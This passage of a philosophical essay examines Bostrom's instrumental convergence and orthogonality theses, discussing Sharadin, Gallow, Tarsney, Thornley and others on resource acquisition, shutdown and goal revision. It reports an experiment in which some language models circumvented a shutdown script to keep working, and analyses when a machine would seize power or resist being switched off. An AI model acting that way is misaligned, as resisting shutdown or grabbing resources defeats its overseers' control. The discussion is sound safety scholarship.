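If he is right, the .001 difference in the machine's chances doesn't by itself show that extreme acquisition has only a slight advantage. But rejecting proportionalism doesn't show that the advantage is large either. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* (2016) describes Schroeder as treating the weight of reasons as a normative matter, which he thinks proportionalism cannot explain. On his view, a defender of Bostrom would have to explain why a .001 increase in the chance of proving a theorem deserves much weight, and it wouldn't be enough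 to say that the increase helps with the goal.

Both *Why I'm still a proportionalist* and Evers, in *In Defence of Proportionalism*, argue that someone who bases reasons on desires should base their weight on desires too. In one of Schroeder's examples, Aunt Margaret badly wants to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars. She would have to build a spacecraft, and it seems that she ought not to. Evers answers that a proportionalist can agree, because she has very little chance of reaching Mars. A harder case is a psychopath who strongly wants to torture puppies and is sure to succeed, since it is uncomfortable to say that he has a strong reason to do it. Evers replies that the intuition behind desire-based theories is also about weight. If someone who likes dancing has a reason to go to a party with dancing, then someone who doesn't care much about dancing has no strong reason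 to go. Evers thinks Schroeder must either accept that such intuitions show that weight depends on desires or stop using them to show that reasons do.

Evers has a different worry about proportionalism. Someone may feel an intense desire to eat a mountain of chocolate and still judge that there is little reason to eat it, so the weight of a reason can't depend on how intense a desire feels. Evers proposes that there is more reason to do one thing than another if the agent prefers it, or would prefer it given true beliefs about what it would achieve. This ranks actions but doesn't give an amount like .001*g*. The ranking also depends on everything the agent cares about, so we could know that extreme resources would help with one of its goals without knowing whether it had more reason to acquire them than to leave them alone.

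### Whether convergent reasons are weak

Sharadin suspects that even if agents have dangerous convergent reasons, those reasons are very weak, perhaps as weak as a reason can be. He refers readers to a companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?* (2024), for the argument.

On Bedke's measure, whether the suspicion is right depends on what we compare. The theorem-proving machine's reason for extreme acquisition has a strength of .791*g*, which is not weak and is greater than that of its reason for anything else. But nearly all of that strength also supports moderate acquisition, and only .001*g* favours extreme over moderate acquisition. Sharadin thinks it plausible that agents with a reason to acquire extreme resources will also have strong reasons to acquire moderate ones, and leaves open which option the balance of reasons will favour.

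The advantage of extreme acquisition is also small only because moderate resources work so well in this example. If they gave the machine a .500 chance of success instead of .990, extreme acquisition would be ahead by .491*g*, and only a very large drawback would reverse the choice. We can't tell from Bostrom's claim that resources help with almost any goal which case is more typical.

Small advantages might also add up. If a machine had a hundred goals, each of weight *g*, and extreme resources made each of them .001 more likely to be achieved, the total advantage would be .1*g*. Bedke warns against simply adding reasons together, because an action can make each of two ends more likely without making it likely that the agent achieves both. Staying at home might help someone finish a paper or mark students' work, but there may not be time for both. This is a problem if the agent especially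 wants to achieve both. If each goal's weight doesn't depend on whether the others are achieved, adding is correct, provided the probabilities reflect that the machine can't spend the same energy twice.

How many agents have a reason doesn't determine how strong it is. Tarsney distinguishes degrees of convergence by how likely an agent with random goals is to choose the better position. Convergence is strict if the agent is more likely to choose it than the alternative, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1. An absolutely convergent advantage could still be tiny. If some resource raised every agent's chance of success from .990 to .991 at no cost, every agent would choose to have it but would give it up to avoid a cost of .002*g*.

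For a promotionalist, though, a harm gives the machine a reason only if it affects something the machine wants. If taking over the power station were certain to cut off people's electricity, a machine that cared about their electricity even a five-hundredth as much as it cared about its theorem would have more reason to leave the station alone. A machine that wanted only the proof would have no reason to weigh against the extra .001*g*, so it would have most reason to take the station.

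## The objection that promotion is relative to an alternative

In the theorem example, extreme resources gave the machine a far better chance than no resources, but hardly a better chance than moderate ones. How much they help depends on what we compare them with, and Sharadin bases his main objection to Bostrom on this. If promotion is contrastive, an agent can only have an instrumental reason to acquire extreme resources rather than do something else, so Bostrom's conclusion is incomplete until we specify the alternative.

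### Brett and the poison

Sharadin gives a mock argument that a man called Brett has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever his goals are. Unless Brett wants to die, he is more likely to get what he wants by eating people than by eating poison. Eating people therefore promotes his goals, and by promotionalism he has a reason to do it, which seems to make him dangerous.

But the conclusion omits the comparison with poison. If we include it, the argument shows only that Brett has a reason to eat people rather than poison. Nearly everyone has such a reason, and it should worry Brett's neighbours only if he is likely to have nothing else to eat.

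Bostrom's argument needs the same repair. If *C* is the alternative, it becomes:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme resources rather than do *C* if and only if acquiring them rather than doing *C* promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever its goals are, acquiring extreme resources rather than doing *C* promotes them.
3. So, almost whatever its goals are, it has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme resources rather than do *C*.

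This argument is valid whatever *C* is. But it is frightening only if some *C* both makes premise 2 true and makes the conclusion dangerous, and Sharadin doubts that any does.

Brett's case shows that an option can look good merely because we compared it with a terrible one, but not that Bostrom made that mistake. The argument about Brett is silly because we know he could eat bread, which would serve nearly all his goals at least as well. It is much less obvious that moderate resources would serve nearly all of a machine's goals as well as extreme ones.

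### Extreme resources rather than what?

If *C* is acquiring no resources at all, Premise 2 is very plausible, since an agent with nothing can't do much. But Sharadin argues that the resulting reason is dangerous only when an agent has to choose between extreme resources and none. That is one very specific situation, whereas Bostrom claimed that agents would have dangerous reasons in many.

We could also make the choice between everything and nothing rarer by giving every agent, human or artificial, a basic income that guaranteed moderate resources. Sharadin's point is that if superintelligent agents were dangerous almost whatever they wanted, we couldn't make them safe just by giving them a basic income. He isn't proposing this as a safety policy, and he doesn't say that it would remove the reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. A machine with a basic income would still have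 that reason, but it would also have the option of moderate resources.

Now suppose *C* is acquiring moderate resources. If people are safe while machines acquire moderate resources but not when they acquire extreme ones, a reason to prefer extreme resources would be dangerous in many situations. But premise 2 is now false for many goals. Sharadin's example is wanting to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, for which a dollar is as good as a million. He calls such goals "easy". Other goals, which he calls "humble", rule out extreme resources, such as the goal of being middle-class.

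Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without any information about the agent's goals. A defender who replies that most of a superintelligent agent's likely goals would require extreme resources is relying on such information. Sharadin concludes that an agent with certain goals could be very dangerous, but that we can't infer the danger from instrumental convergence alone.

### Whether a dollar is as good as a million

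The gum example requires the two chances of success to be exactly equal, because on the contrastive definition any difference, however small, is enough for promotion. They may not be. Someone with one dollar might lose it on the way to the shop, while someone with a million could use another. Bostrom's machine keeps checking its 32 paperclips because of the same sort of tiny doubt. If extreme resources could always reduce such doubts a little further, premise 2 might be true of moderate resources after all.

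Sharadin's example depends largely on the words "right now." Having a million dollars might help slightly, but anyone who stopped to acquire a million first would not be buying gum right now. A machine whose goal was to buy a stick of gum at any time would not have to act immediately, and could spend a century making sure that it succeeded.

Checking has limits, however. Suppose the paperclip machine is .99 sure that it has 32 good paperclips. If it can't make any more, then a check might leave it more confident or less confident, but won't make success any more likely. A check helps only if the machine can act on bad news. Suppose it can replace faulty clips, and each check independently catches 99% of any remaining mistakes. After one check, its chance of success is

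.99 + (.01 × .99) = .9999,

and after two it is .999999. The first check adds .0099 and the second only .000099. Neither requires a power station.

The machine also has to consider the risks of acquiring more. Let *d* be the chance that it will fail if it acquires only moderate resources, and let *r* be the chance that an attempt to acquire extreme resources would itself ruin the goal. Even if the attempt removed every other source of failure,

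*pr*(*G* | extreme) ≤ 1 − *r*, while *pr*(*G* | moderate) = 1 − *d*.

So acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources can promote the goal only if *r* is less than *d*. After two checks, *d* is one in a million. If the machine tried to seize the electricity grid, engineers might switch the machine off and melt down the paperclips. Unless the chance of that is below one in a million, the machine has a reason to leave the grid alone.

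This is weaker than Sharadin's claim that extreme resources make no difference to easy goals, but it is enough for most practical purposes. This claim fails for a machine so powerful that it could take the grid at almost no risk. Tarsney also thinks near-absolute power would tempt most agents, unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. A machine with an easy goal already has very good prospects, so it would have little to gain from such power.

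Humble goals are less safe than they look, because they can limit what a machine uses without limiting what it controls. A machine whose goal is to run forever on no more than ten kilowatts might want control of a power station to make sure of its supply. By contrast, owning a fortune would defeat a person's goal of being middle-class even if she never spent it.

### When all three levels are available

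Sharadin's treatment of easy goals leaves another gap. If moderate and extreme resources are equally good for buying gum, the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other, but it does give the agent a reason to acquire either rather than nothing. The agent might then acquire extreme resources even though moderate ones would have been enough.

In Tarsney's model, an agent picks at random between equally good options. If moderate and extreme resources are equally good and acquiring nothing is worse, the agent will acquire extreme resources half the time. So the reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none can be dangerous even when there is a moderate option, if that option is no better than the extreme one. Sharadin, by contrast, says that this reason is dangerous only if the agent must choose between extreme resources and none.

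For safety, we want the agent to have a reason to acquire moderate *rather than* extreme resources. The goal of being middle-class provides one, because becoming very rich would defeat it. With easy goals, the reason is usually that acquiring more takes time and involves risk, as it does for the gum buyer who goes off to make a million. Exact ties are therefore probably uncommon, and Brett too is likely to find bread less trouble than people. But a machine that could acquire extreme resources quickly, safely and without delaying anything else might be close to a tie, and its goal would then give it little reason to prefer moderate resources.

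### Shutdown leaves less room for compromise

An agent can often take a moderate amount of resources, but it is harder to see what a moderate version of self-preservation, the first of Bostrom's convergent aims, would be. If people are about to switch a machine off, it will either stay on or go off, and for most unfinished goals it would do better to stay on. Sharadin says that his argument also works for other dangerous behaviour, such as acquiring extreme power or influence, but power and influence come in degrees, as resources do.

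*Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes the comparison explicit. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone will press it. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects when the button stays unpressed to the one it expects when the button is pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. For such an agent, leaving the button alone is a worse option than trying to prevent the pressing.

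Choices like this can arise in ordinary tasks. In an experiment that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models that are now fairly old, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, got round the script and answered further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

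The models had instructions to finish a task that shutdown would have interrupted, so the results don't show that they wanted to survive. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting once they were told exactly how to comply. Neither outcome would have caused anyone significant harm. But the experiment did make the models choose between finishing their work and allowing shutdown, and that choice could plausibly arise often.

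Sharadin could reply that a machine with an easy goal, such as buying gum, needs to stay on only until it has achieved the goal. After that, staying on rather than going off promotes nothing. He could also point out that people can sometimes improve the alternative, for example by giving machines a basic income.

Thorstad describes a fanciful way of doing that. He is criticising theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that collects rewards as it moves between states. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. The theorems imply, roughly, that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, the agent does at least as well by going somewhere with more options. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent might just count sheep. The agent can never leave Dreamland either, but if the network is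 big enough, the theorems imply that it does at least as well by going there for most ways of assigning rewards.

Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same and would not be tempted by them. But if so, we can't infer much from the number of states about whether the agent would avoid ordinary shutdown either. That depends on how much the agent values the alternative, and adding options to the alternative doesn't by itself make it valuable.

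### Whether fit helps Bostrom

Sharadin also considers whether Bostrom could avoid the problem by using fit instead of probability. He uses the original, simplest version of fit, which compares the world after an action with the world before it.

If we order all the possible worlds by how many resources the sand-counter has, there seems to be no reason for the worlds where it has more to match its goal better, unless the goal itself involves having resources. If Sharadin has a million dollars and wants a stick of gum, another dollar doesn't bring the world any closer to what he wants.

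The natural reply is that a richer machine is more likely to finish counting the sand. Sharadin answers that this reintroduces probability, so we must again choose a baseline or name an alternative.

His argument succeeds against the simple version of fit, but that version also excludes ordinary means, such as filling an empty tank to drive to the State Fair. So the fact that extreme resources don't promote goals by this test is weak evidence about whether they are useful.

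Expected fit, the account that Sharadin and Dellsén favour, does count such means, because it depends on what will probably happen next. Sharadin says that his contrastive objection applies equally to this account. Expected fit is also relative to an alternative, but for some goals it gives a result that supports Bostrom when the probability account does not.

Suppose the sand-counter wants to count every grain of sand on Earth but has no chance of finishing, whatever resources it acquires. On contrastive probabilism, extreme resources then don't promote the goal even compared with none, since the probability of complete success is 0 either way. But suppose it can expect to count 60% of the sand with moderate resources and 90% with extreme ones, after allowing for the risks. If fit is the fraction it counts, extreme resources give the higher expected fit, so acquiring them rather than moderate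 ones promotes the goal. Expected fit therefore makes convergence easier to defend for goals that are too big to complete.

### Open-ended goals

It is also impossible to finish calculating the decimals of pi, because there is no last digit. Sharadin calls such goals "open-ended" and notes that Bostrom mostly uses them as his examples, largely ignoring easy and humble goals. It seems obvious that more computers would always help a machine calculate pi.

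Sharadin is willing to suppose that extreme resources promote open-ended goals, because Bostrom would still have to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals. But he also thinks supposing this confuses having resources with pursuing them. Sharadin would be happy to have many millions of dollars, for example, but he would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones, and its failures can be more devastating, so a machine calculating pi shouldn't automatically expect to get more digits by pursuing extreme resources.

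Many machines might still expect more digits, though, and how much risk a machine should take to get them depends partly on how much it values them. Suppose that moderate resources would certainly yield 10 trillion digits, and that extreme resources would yield 1,000 trillion, but that a failed attempt to acquire them would leave the machine with none. If *n* is the number of digits in trillions, here are two ways of measuring how well the result fits the goal:

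| Measure of fit | Fit with moderate resources | Fit with extreme resources | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/2ⁿ | .999 | Almost 1 | About 0.1% |
| *n*/(*n* + 1,000) | .0099 | .5 | About 98% |

Both machines always prefer more digits to fewer. The machine using the first measure is nearly satisfied with 10 trillion, so its goal is almost as safe as an easy one. The other would accept a 98% risk of losing everything. We therefore can't determine whether a machine should pursue extreme resources from the fact that its goal is open-ended, or from the fact that pursuing them is risky.

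Sharadin also treats pursuing moderate resources and pursuing extreme ones as alternatives, but a machine could do first one and then the other. It could use moderate resources to become more capable, and acquire the rest once failure was less likely. We would then have to compare stopping at moderate resources with continuing, and the risks of trying to get everything at once would not settle that comparison.

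### Whether the objection needs contrastivism

Someone who rejects contrastivism can say that Brett has a reason to eat people, not just a reason to eat them rather than something else. On Elson's account, he does have such a reason if he could do something worse for his goals, such as eating poison. But Brett has at least as strong a reason to eat bread, so we still have no grounds for expecting him to eat people. The same goes for a machine with an easy goal. It may have a strong reason to acquire extreme resources, but if moderate ones would work equally well, it has an equally strong reason to acquire those, whichever baseline we compare both against.

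So the more important claim in Sharadin's objection is that moderate resources are often enough, and it doesn't depend on contrastivism. Thorstad makes a similar point without any theory of promotion when he says that people can want money without pursuing it to a catastrophic degree.

Contrastivism does affect what we should say about Bostrom's conclusion. If we reject it, we can accept that almost every agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources, and add that this reason may not favour them over moderate ones. Contrastivists need the conclusion to specify an alternative, but Bostrom could supply one. Sharadin and Dellsén allow people to say that an action "promotes" a goal as shorthand, usually for a comparison with not doing the action. If a machine would otherwise acquire moderate resources, then not acquiring extreme resources means acquiring moderate ones. On this reading, Bostrom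 was already making the dangerous claim that agents have a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, and his difficulty is to show that this is true of almost any goal.

Later work on convergence has hardly discussed the contrastive argument. Tarsney cites Sharadin's paper as an example of scepticism about convergence arguments without discussing its argument, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists it among the criticisms of those arguments. But Tarsney's own account suggests how a defender of Bostrom could reply. He defines convergence in terms of a choice between two actions, so every claim about it already names an alternative. He still finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, so making the comparison explicit doesn't by itself defeat instrumental convergence.

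Tarsney's stronger result requires that the agent can adjust every lottery slightly in any direction. Sharadin's easy goals violate this condition if moderate resources already make some outcome certain, because no amount of power can raise a probability above 1. If moderate resources only make the outcome very likely, extreme resources could still improve its chances, and the agent's reason to acquire them would depend on whether the improvement outweighed the risk of trying.

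## Whether convergence is compatible with orthogonality

Bostrom's two theses are compatible because orthogonality is about final goals and convergence is about means. For example, people with very different ambitions can all want money.

Convergence and orthogonality could still conflict in three ways. First, convergence is said to hold for "almost any goal", which is a claim about how goals are distributed, and orthogonality implies nothing about that distribution. Second, if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is unclear how we can know about reasons that depend on them. Third, an agent intelligent enough to recognise its instrumental reasons might also recognise a reason to give up a worthless goal.

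### Possible goals and probable goals

If nearly any goal is possible, then some possible goals are ones that resources would not help with. A machine could want to destroy itself immediately, or never to own a computer. Sharadin points out that such cases don't refute Bostrom, who claims only that convergent reasons hold for a wide range of goals. But the fact that a kind of goal is possible doesn't show how much of the range of possible goals it makes up.

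Counting goals doesn't tell us which of two actions most goals favour. Gallow proves that if the actions differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. Similarly, infinitely many whole numbers are multiples of ten and infinitely many are not. Although most seem not to be, someone could list all the whole numbers with nine multiples of ten before each of the others. "Most" has a clear meaning, for numbers or goals, only once we have said how to draw one.

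The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly infer a claim about probability from the claim about possibility, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. The word "orthogonal" encourages this inference because in statistics it means "uncorrelated", and whether intelligence and goals are correlated depends on how common each combination is, not just on which combinations could exist.

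### Pairing each goal with its opposite

Another argument is that convergence can't be true of almost all goals under any weighting that gives each goal the same weight as its opposite. Bostrom, Sharadin, Gallow and Tarsney don't present this argument or the reply to it in this form, but a reader anticipated much of both in a comment on an online draft of Gallow's paper.

Let *G* be the goal that all the sand on Boracay gets counted, and let not *G* be the goal that it doesn't. For any action *A*,

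*pr*(not *G* | *A*) = 1 − *pr*(*G* | *A*).

If *A* makes *G* more likely than *C* does, it makes not-*G* less likely. On the contrastive account, doing *A* rather than *C* then promotes *G* and does not promote not-*G*. If we pair every goal with its opposite, doing *A* rather than *C* promotes at most one goal in each pair, and therefore at most half of all goals. This seems to refute every convergence claim, including the modest claim that having some resources is better than having none.

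(The argument doesn't work with Elson's baseline, the worst available option. If three actions give *G* chances of .2, .5 and .8, the middle one beats the worst option for *G* and also the worst option for not *G*, so it promotes both. But it seems odd to count this in favour of convergence.)

The mistake is to use the same probabilities for both agents. What happens after a machine acquires computers depends on what it does with them, and a machine with the opposite goal would do something else. Suppose the sand has a .2 chance of getting counted if the machine acquires no computers, whichever goal it has:

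| The machine's goal | Chance of success without computers | Chance of success with computers |
|---|---|---|
| The sand gets counted | .2 | .9 |
| The sand never gets counted | .8 | .95 |

If the first machine gets the computers, the chance that the sand stays uncounted falls to .1, as the equation requires. But that is irrelevant to the second machine, which would use the computers to keep surveyors off the beach. Whether an action promotes a goal depends on the probabilities for an agent that has that goal, so acquiring computers can promote both goals.

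The reply works only if the agent has something left to decide. If pressing a button would start an automatic count, both machines face the same probabilities, and pressing it promotes only one of their goals. The reply also doesn't help with goals about resources themselves, such as never owning a computer. And it assumes that the agent will still have its goal when it uses what it has acquired. A sand-counter that expected to have the opposite goal tomorrow might do better not to acquire the computers.

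Tarsney builds this assumption into his model. He values each position an agent could be in by the best the agent can expect to do from there if it keeps pursuing its present goals. So the pairing argument doesn't limit convergence to half of all goals, but the reply doesn't show that convergence holds for nearly all of them. To work out the true proportion, we need a probability for each goal.

### Gallow's random desires

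Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns a number *D*(*W*) to each way the whole world could turn out, *W*, and the number is higher the better *W* satisfies her. He assumes that the expected value of *D*(*W*) is the same, *μ*, for every world. He also assumes that *D*(*W*) is as likely to be above *μ* by any given amount as below it by that amount, and that we can't learn anything about how much she likes some worlds from how much she likes others.

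Gallow asks what Sia would choose, not just what would be useful to her, so he is testing the part of Bostrom's thesis that Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit. In a single choice between two actions, she is as likely to prefer either one. This is because replacing each *D*(*W*) with 2*μ* − *D*(*W*) reverses all her preferences between actions, and on his assumptions the reversed desires are exactly as likely as the originals. This is the pairing argument again, with degrees of satisfaction in place of success and failure.

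With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to come out best. Gallow shows this by adding the assumption that her desires for each world follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If *P_A*(*W*) is the probability of world *W* given action *A*, the spread of her expected utility for *A* is then proportional to

√(Σ *P_A*(*W*)²).

For an action that is certain to bring about one world, this is 1. For an action with four equally likely results, it is √(4 × (1/4)²) = 1/2. An action with many possible results averages over worlds Sia likes and worlds she doesn't, so it is seldom her best or worst option. She is therefore biased towards actions that leave less to chance.

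Gallow doubts that this bias supports anything on Bostrom's list. If anything, it counts against cognitive enhancement, because Sia can't easily predict what she would choose after becoming cleverer. A plan to eliminate humanity might also leave a good deal to chance, since it would depend on how people responded. The bias is also limited, because if Sia has three actions to choose from, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

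He finds two further biases when one choice leads to another. One is a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take a prize today or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for a hundred days. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 99% chance that she will wait on the first day.

The remaining bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can choose between *a* and *b*, but if she changes them, she will certainly choose *a*. If she also cares whether her desires change, she has three outcomes to compare: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler can accept this result, because it doesn't imply that an agent who changes its desires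 is irrational. The result also depends on the assumption that changing her desires removes one of her options.

Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, even though a dead agent has no more choices. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. There are eleven plans, and in only one does she take the safe option immediately. If every plan is equally likely, she will probably play. Gallow also finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving technology.

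These results depend heavily on the assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, Sia could then love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. Readers of Gallow's draft objected that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. One gave the example of an agent that makes a long series of small changes to the world, but can first spend a turn improving its technology so that each later change can be ten times larger. The reader agreed that any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferable, but thought that nearly all the best plans could still begin by improving technology.

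Gallow replied that two biases would compete. More plans might begin with better technology, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader then removed both biases by making every result predictable and having each opening move leave the same number of plans. In this adjusted case, if Sia's desires for every world are independent and equally spread, improving technology has no advantage, because each plan is equally likely to lead to her favourite world. But if similar worlds satisfy her similarly, larger changes can bring her closer to a good one sooner. The independence assumption therefore excludes a main reason to expect technology to be useful.

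Gallow reasonably asked his critics what distribution they would use instead. Another reader answered that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training methods produce. That would make convergence an empirical claim about the machines people build, and Gallow himself concludes that the dangers need more empirical work.

### Tarsney's weaker assumptions

Tarsney tries to assume only what ignorance justifies. He assumes that there are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and that the agent gives each a utility between 0 and 1. He also assumes that swapping the utilities of different outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, that no range of utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that utilities are independent.

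This is more general than Gallow's model, but it still doesn't describe agents with orderly goals. A utility function that increases with the number of paperclips is no more likely than one that shuffles the same utilities among the same outcomes. So if outcomes differ only in how many paperclips they contain, a random agent's preferences will almost never follow a simple pattern.

Tarsney nevertheless finds more truth in Bostrom's list than Gallow does. A living agent could presumably get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it has other options as well, so survival is never worse and usually better. His results also support acquiring free information and, under more idealised assumptions, acquiring resources.

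| Convergent aim | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | No general bias | Supported, if doing nothing is as good as being dead |
| Keeping one's goals | Supported in many simple cases | Not tested, because the model assumes that goals stay fixed |
| Cognitive enhancement | No general bias, and perhaps a slight one against | Supported where it provides free information |
| Better technology | No general bias, and perhaps a slight one against | Not discussed separately |
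| Resources | No general bias | Some support, with more idealisation |

Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival largely because they make different assumptions about what an agent might care about. In Tarsney's argument, an agent that lives and does nothing gets the same outcome as one that dies. Gallow describes worlds in enough detail to include what the agent, Sia, chooses, so staying alive and idle is a different world from being dead, and she might prefer either. A machine calculating pi might also prefer not to interrupt its work to collect raw materials. Gallow thinks real agents face choices of this kind.

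Tarsney has a partial answer. He allows that an agent might have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. But if we don't know its preferences, it is just as likely to be attracted to power, so these attitudes should cancel out and the agent should still be more likely to choose a more powerful position. This would preserve the claim that agents are more likely than not to choose power, but not the claim that nearly all of them would, since some could have an arbitrarily strong aversion.

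There are also cases where having more options makes no difference at all. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can go up or down, and three outcomes are possible:

| Choice | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, then left | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, then right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Only going down leaves the agent a further choice. But the agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is equally likely to go either way.

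Neither model shows what goals actual machines will have. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that we should treat those goals as random, and Gallow mentions that a machine trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than anything else. This is compatible with orthogonality, since a goal can be possible even if it almost never occurs.

### What ignorance about goals can show

Whether an agent has reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources depends on its goal, as the easy and humble goals show. A defender of Bostrom might answer that most of a superintelligent agent's likely goals require extreme resources. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a reason to believe this and, more seriously, that the answer is inconsistent with Bostrom's agnosticism about goals.

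The second reply seems too strong. Someone who has no idea how a die will land can still say that it probably won't land on six. Similarly, we could be ignorant of a machine's goal and still think the goal probably requires extreme resources. Tarsney's results have this form, since they start from ignorance and reach conclusions about what an agent will probably choose.

But we know a die has six sides, and we have no reason to favour any of them. It is much harder to say what the corresponding assumption about goals would be. Suppose every goal requires somewhere between one and a million units of energy, and call anything over a thousand extreme. If each number of units is equally likely, 99.9% of goals require extreme amounts. If a goal is equally likely to fall in each of the ranges from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on up to a million, only half do. Both look like ways of assuming nothing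 in particular, and ignorance gives us no reason to choose one over the other, so Sharadin's first reply is the better one.

Bostrom could also give up some of the agnosticism. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require it, since someone can believe that a machine could have any goal and still know which goal a particular machine has. Bostrom himself describes two ways to predict a machine's motives from how it was made. If its designers are competent, we can ask what they want it to do, and if it is a copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. People would probably build very capable machines for ambitious projects more often than for small tasks like buying gum, which gives some reason to expect goals that need a lot of resources. It also gives some reason to expect that people will have chosen the goals, and they might have included limits on how the machine may pursue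 them.

### Whether intelligence would change the goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for danger from superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses, an objection that doesn't depend on how goals are distributed. When people predict that machines will escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. When they say that intelligence could go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving any given goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims, each in its own sense of the word. But a generally intelligent machine could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so orthogonality might not hold for it.

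Müller and Cannon doubt the obvious response, that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough. A chess program that considers only moves on the board is no threat to anyone, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Convergence requires this wider view. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to improve its chances. They ask why a program that can think of all that could never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

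Bostrom answers that a machine could be an excellent planner and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. Even if beliefs about what is good can motivate an agent by themselves, he sees three ways an intelligent machine could keep a worthless goal. It might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might never form such beliefs, however intelligent it was. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

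Müller and Cannon's evidence also does not refute orthogonality. They note that people sometimes revise their goals on reflection. This shows that intelligence makes revision possible, but to refute the thesis they would have to show that sufficient intelligence makes revision inevitable. Still, if most intelligent agents revised worthless goals, a superintelligence whose goal is to count grains of sand could be very improbable, even if possible.

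Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, tries to show that the line isn't arbitrary. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by its present one, so it will usually keep that goal. It might switch for the sake of the paperclips if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy them all unless it did, and offered to maintain a mountain of them in return.

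He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the program will conclude that it isn't, other things being equal. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the program will agree that it is and carry on, because it doesn't care about the Commandments.

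Häggström thinks the program would stop only if three disputed claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels it to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his argument about paperclips is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind, which the Tall Order would deny. Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might replace human beings with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

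Suppose a machine's goal can change as the machine reflects, until it settles. It could settle on almost any goal if orthogonality is true, but only on the one that morality requires if the Tall Order is true. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a position in between, that reflection might eliminate many goals but leave a fair number. If that is right, the convergence thesis would have to be about the goals that remained, and some means that serve most possible goals might not serve most of those.

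### Whether a desire-based theory supports both theses

Müller and Cannon's question is hardest for someone who thinks that reasons come from what is worth doing. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to recognise their instrumental reasons, but on a value-based theory the sand-counter has no reason to acquire computers for counting sand. To keep both convergence and orthogonality, a value-based theorist could say that the machine recognises what would increase its count but not what is worth doing. Such a mind is possible, but it would acquire the computers because it is good at planning, not because it has a reason to.

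A desire-based theory makes the combination much easier to defend. On such a theory, the sand-counter could recognise every reason it had and keep counting. The line that looked arbitrary to Müller and Cannon then separates the reasons the machine has from those it lacks.

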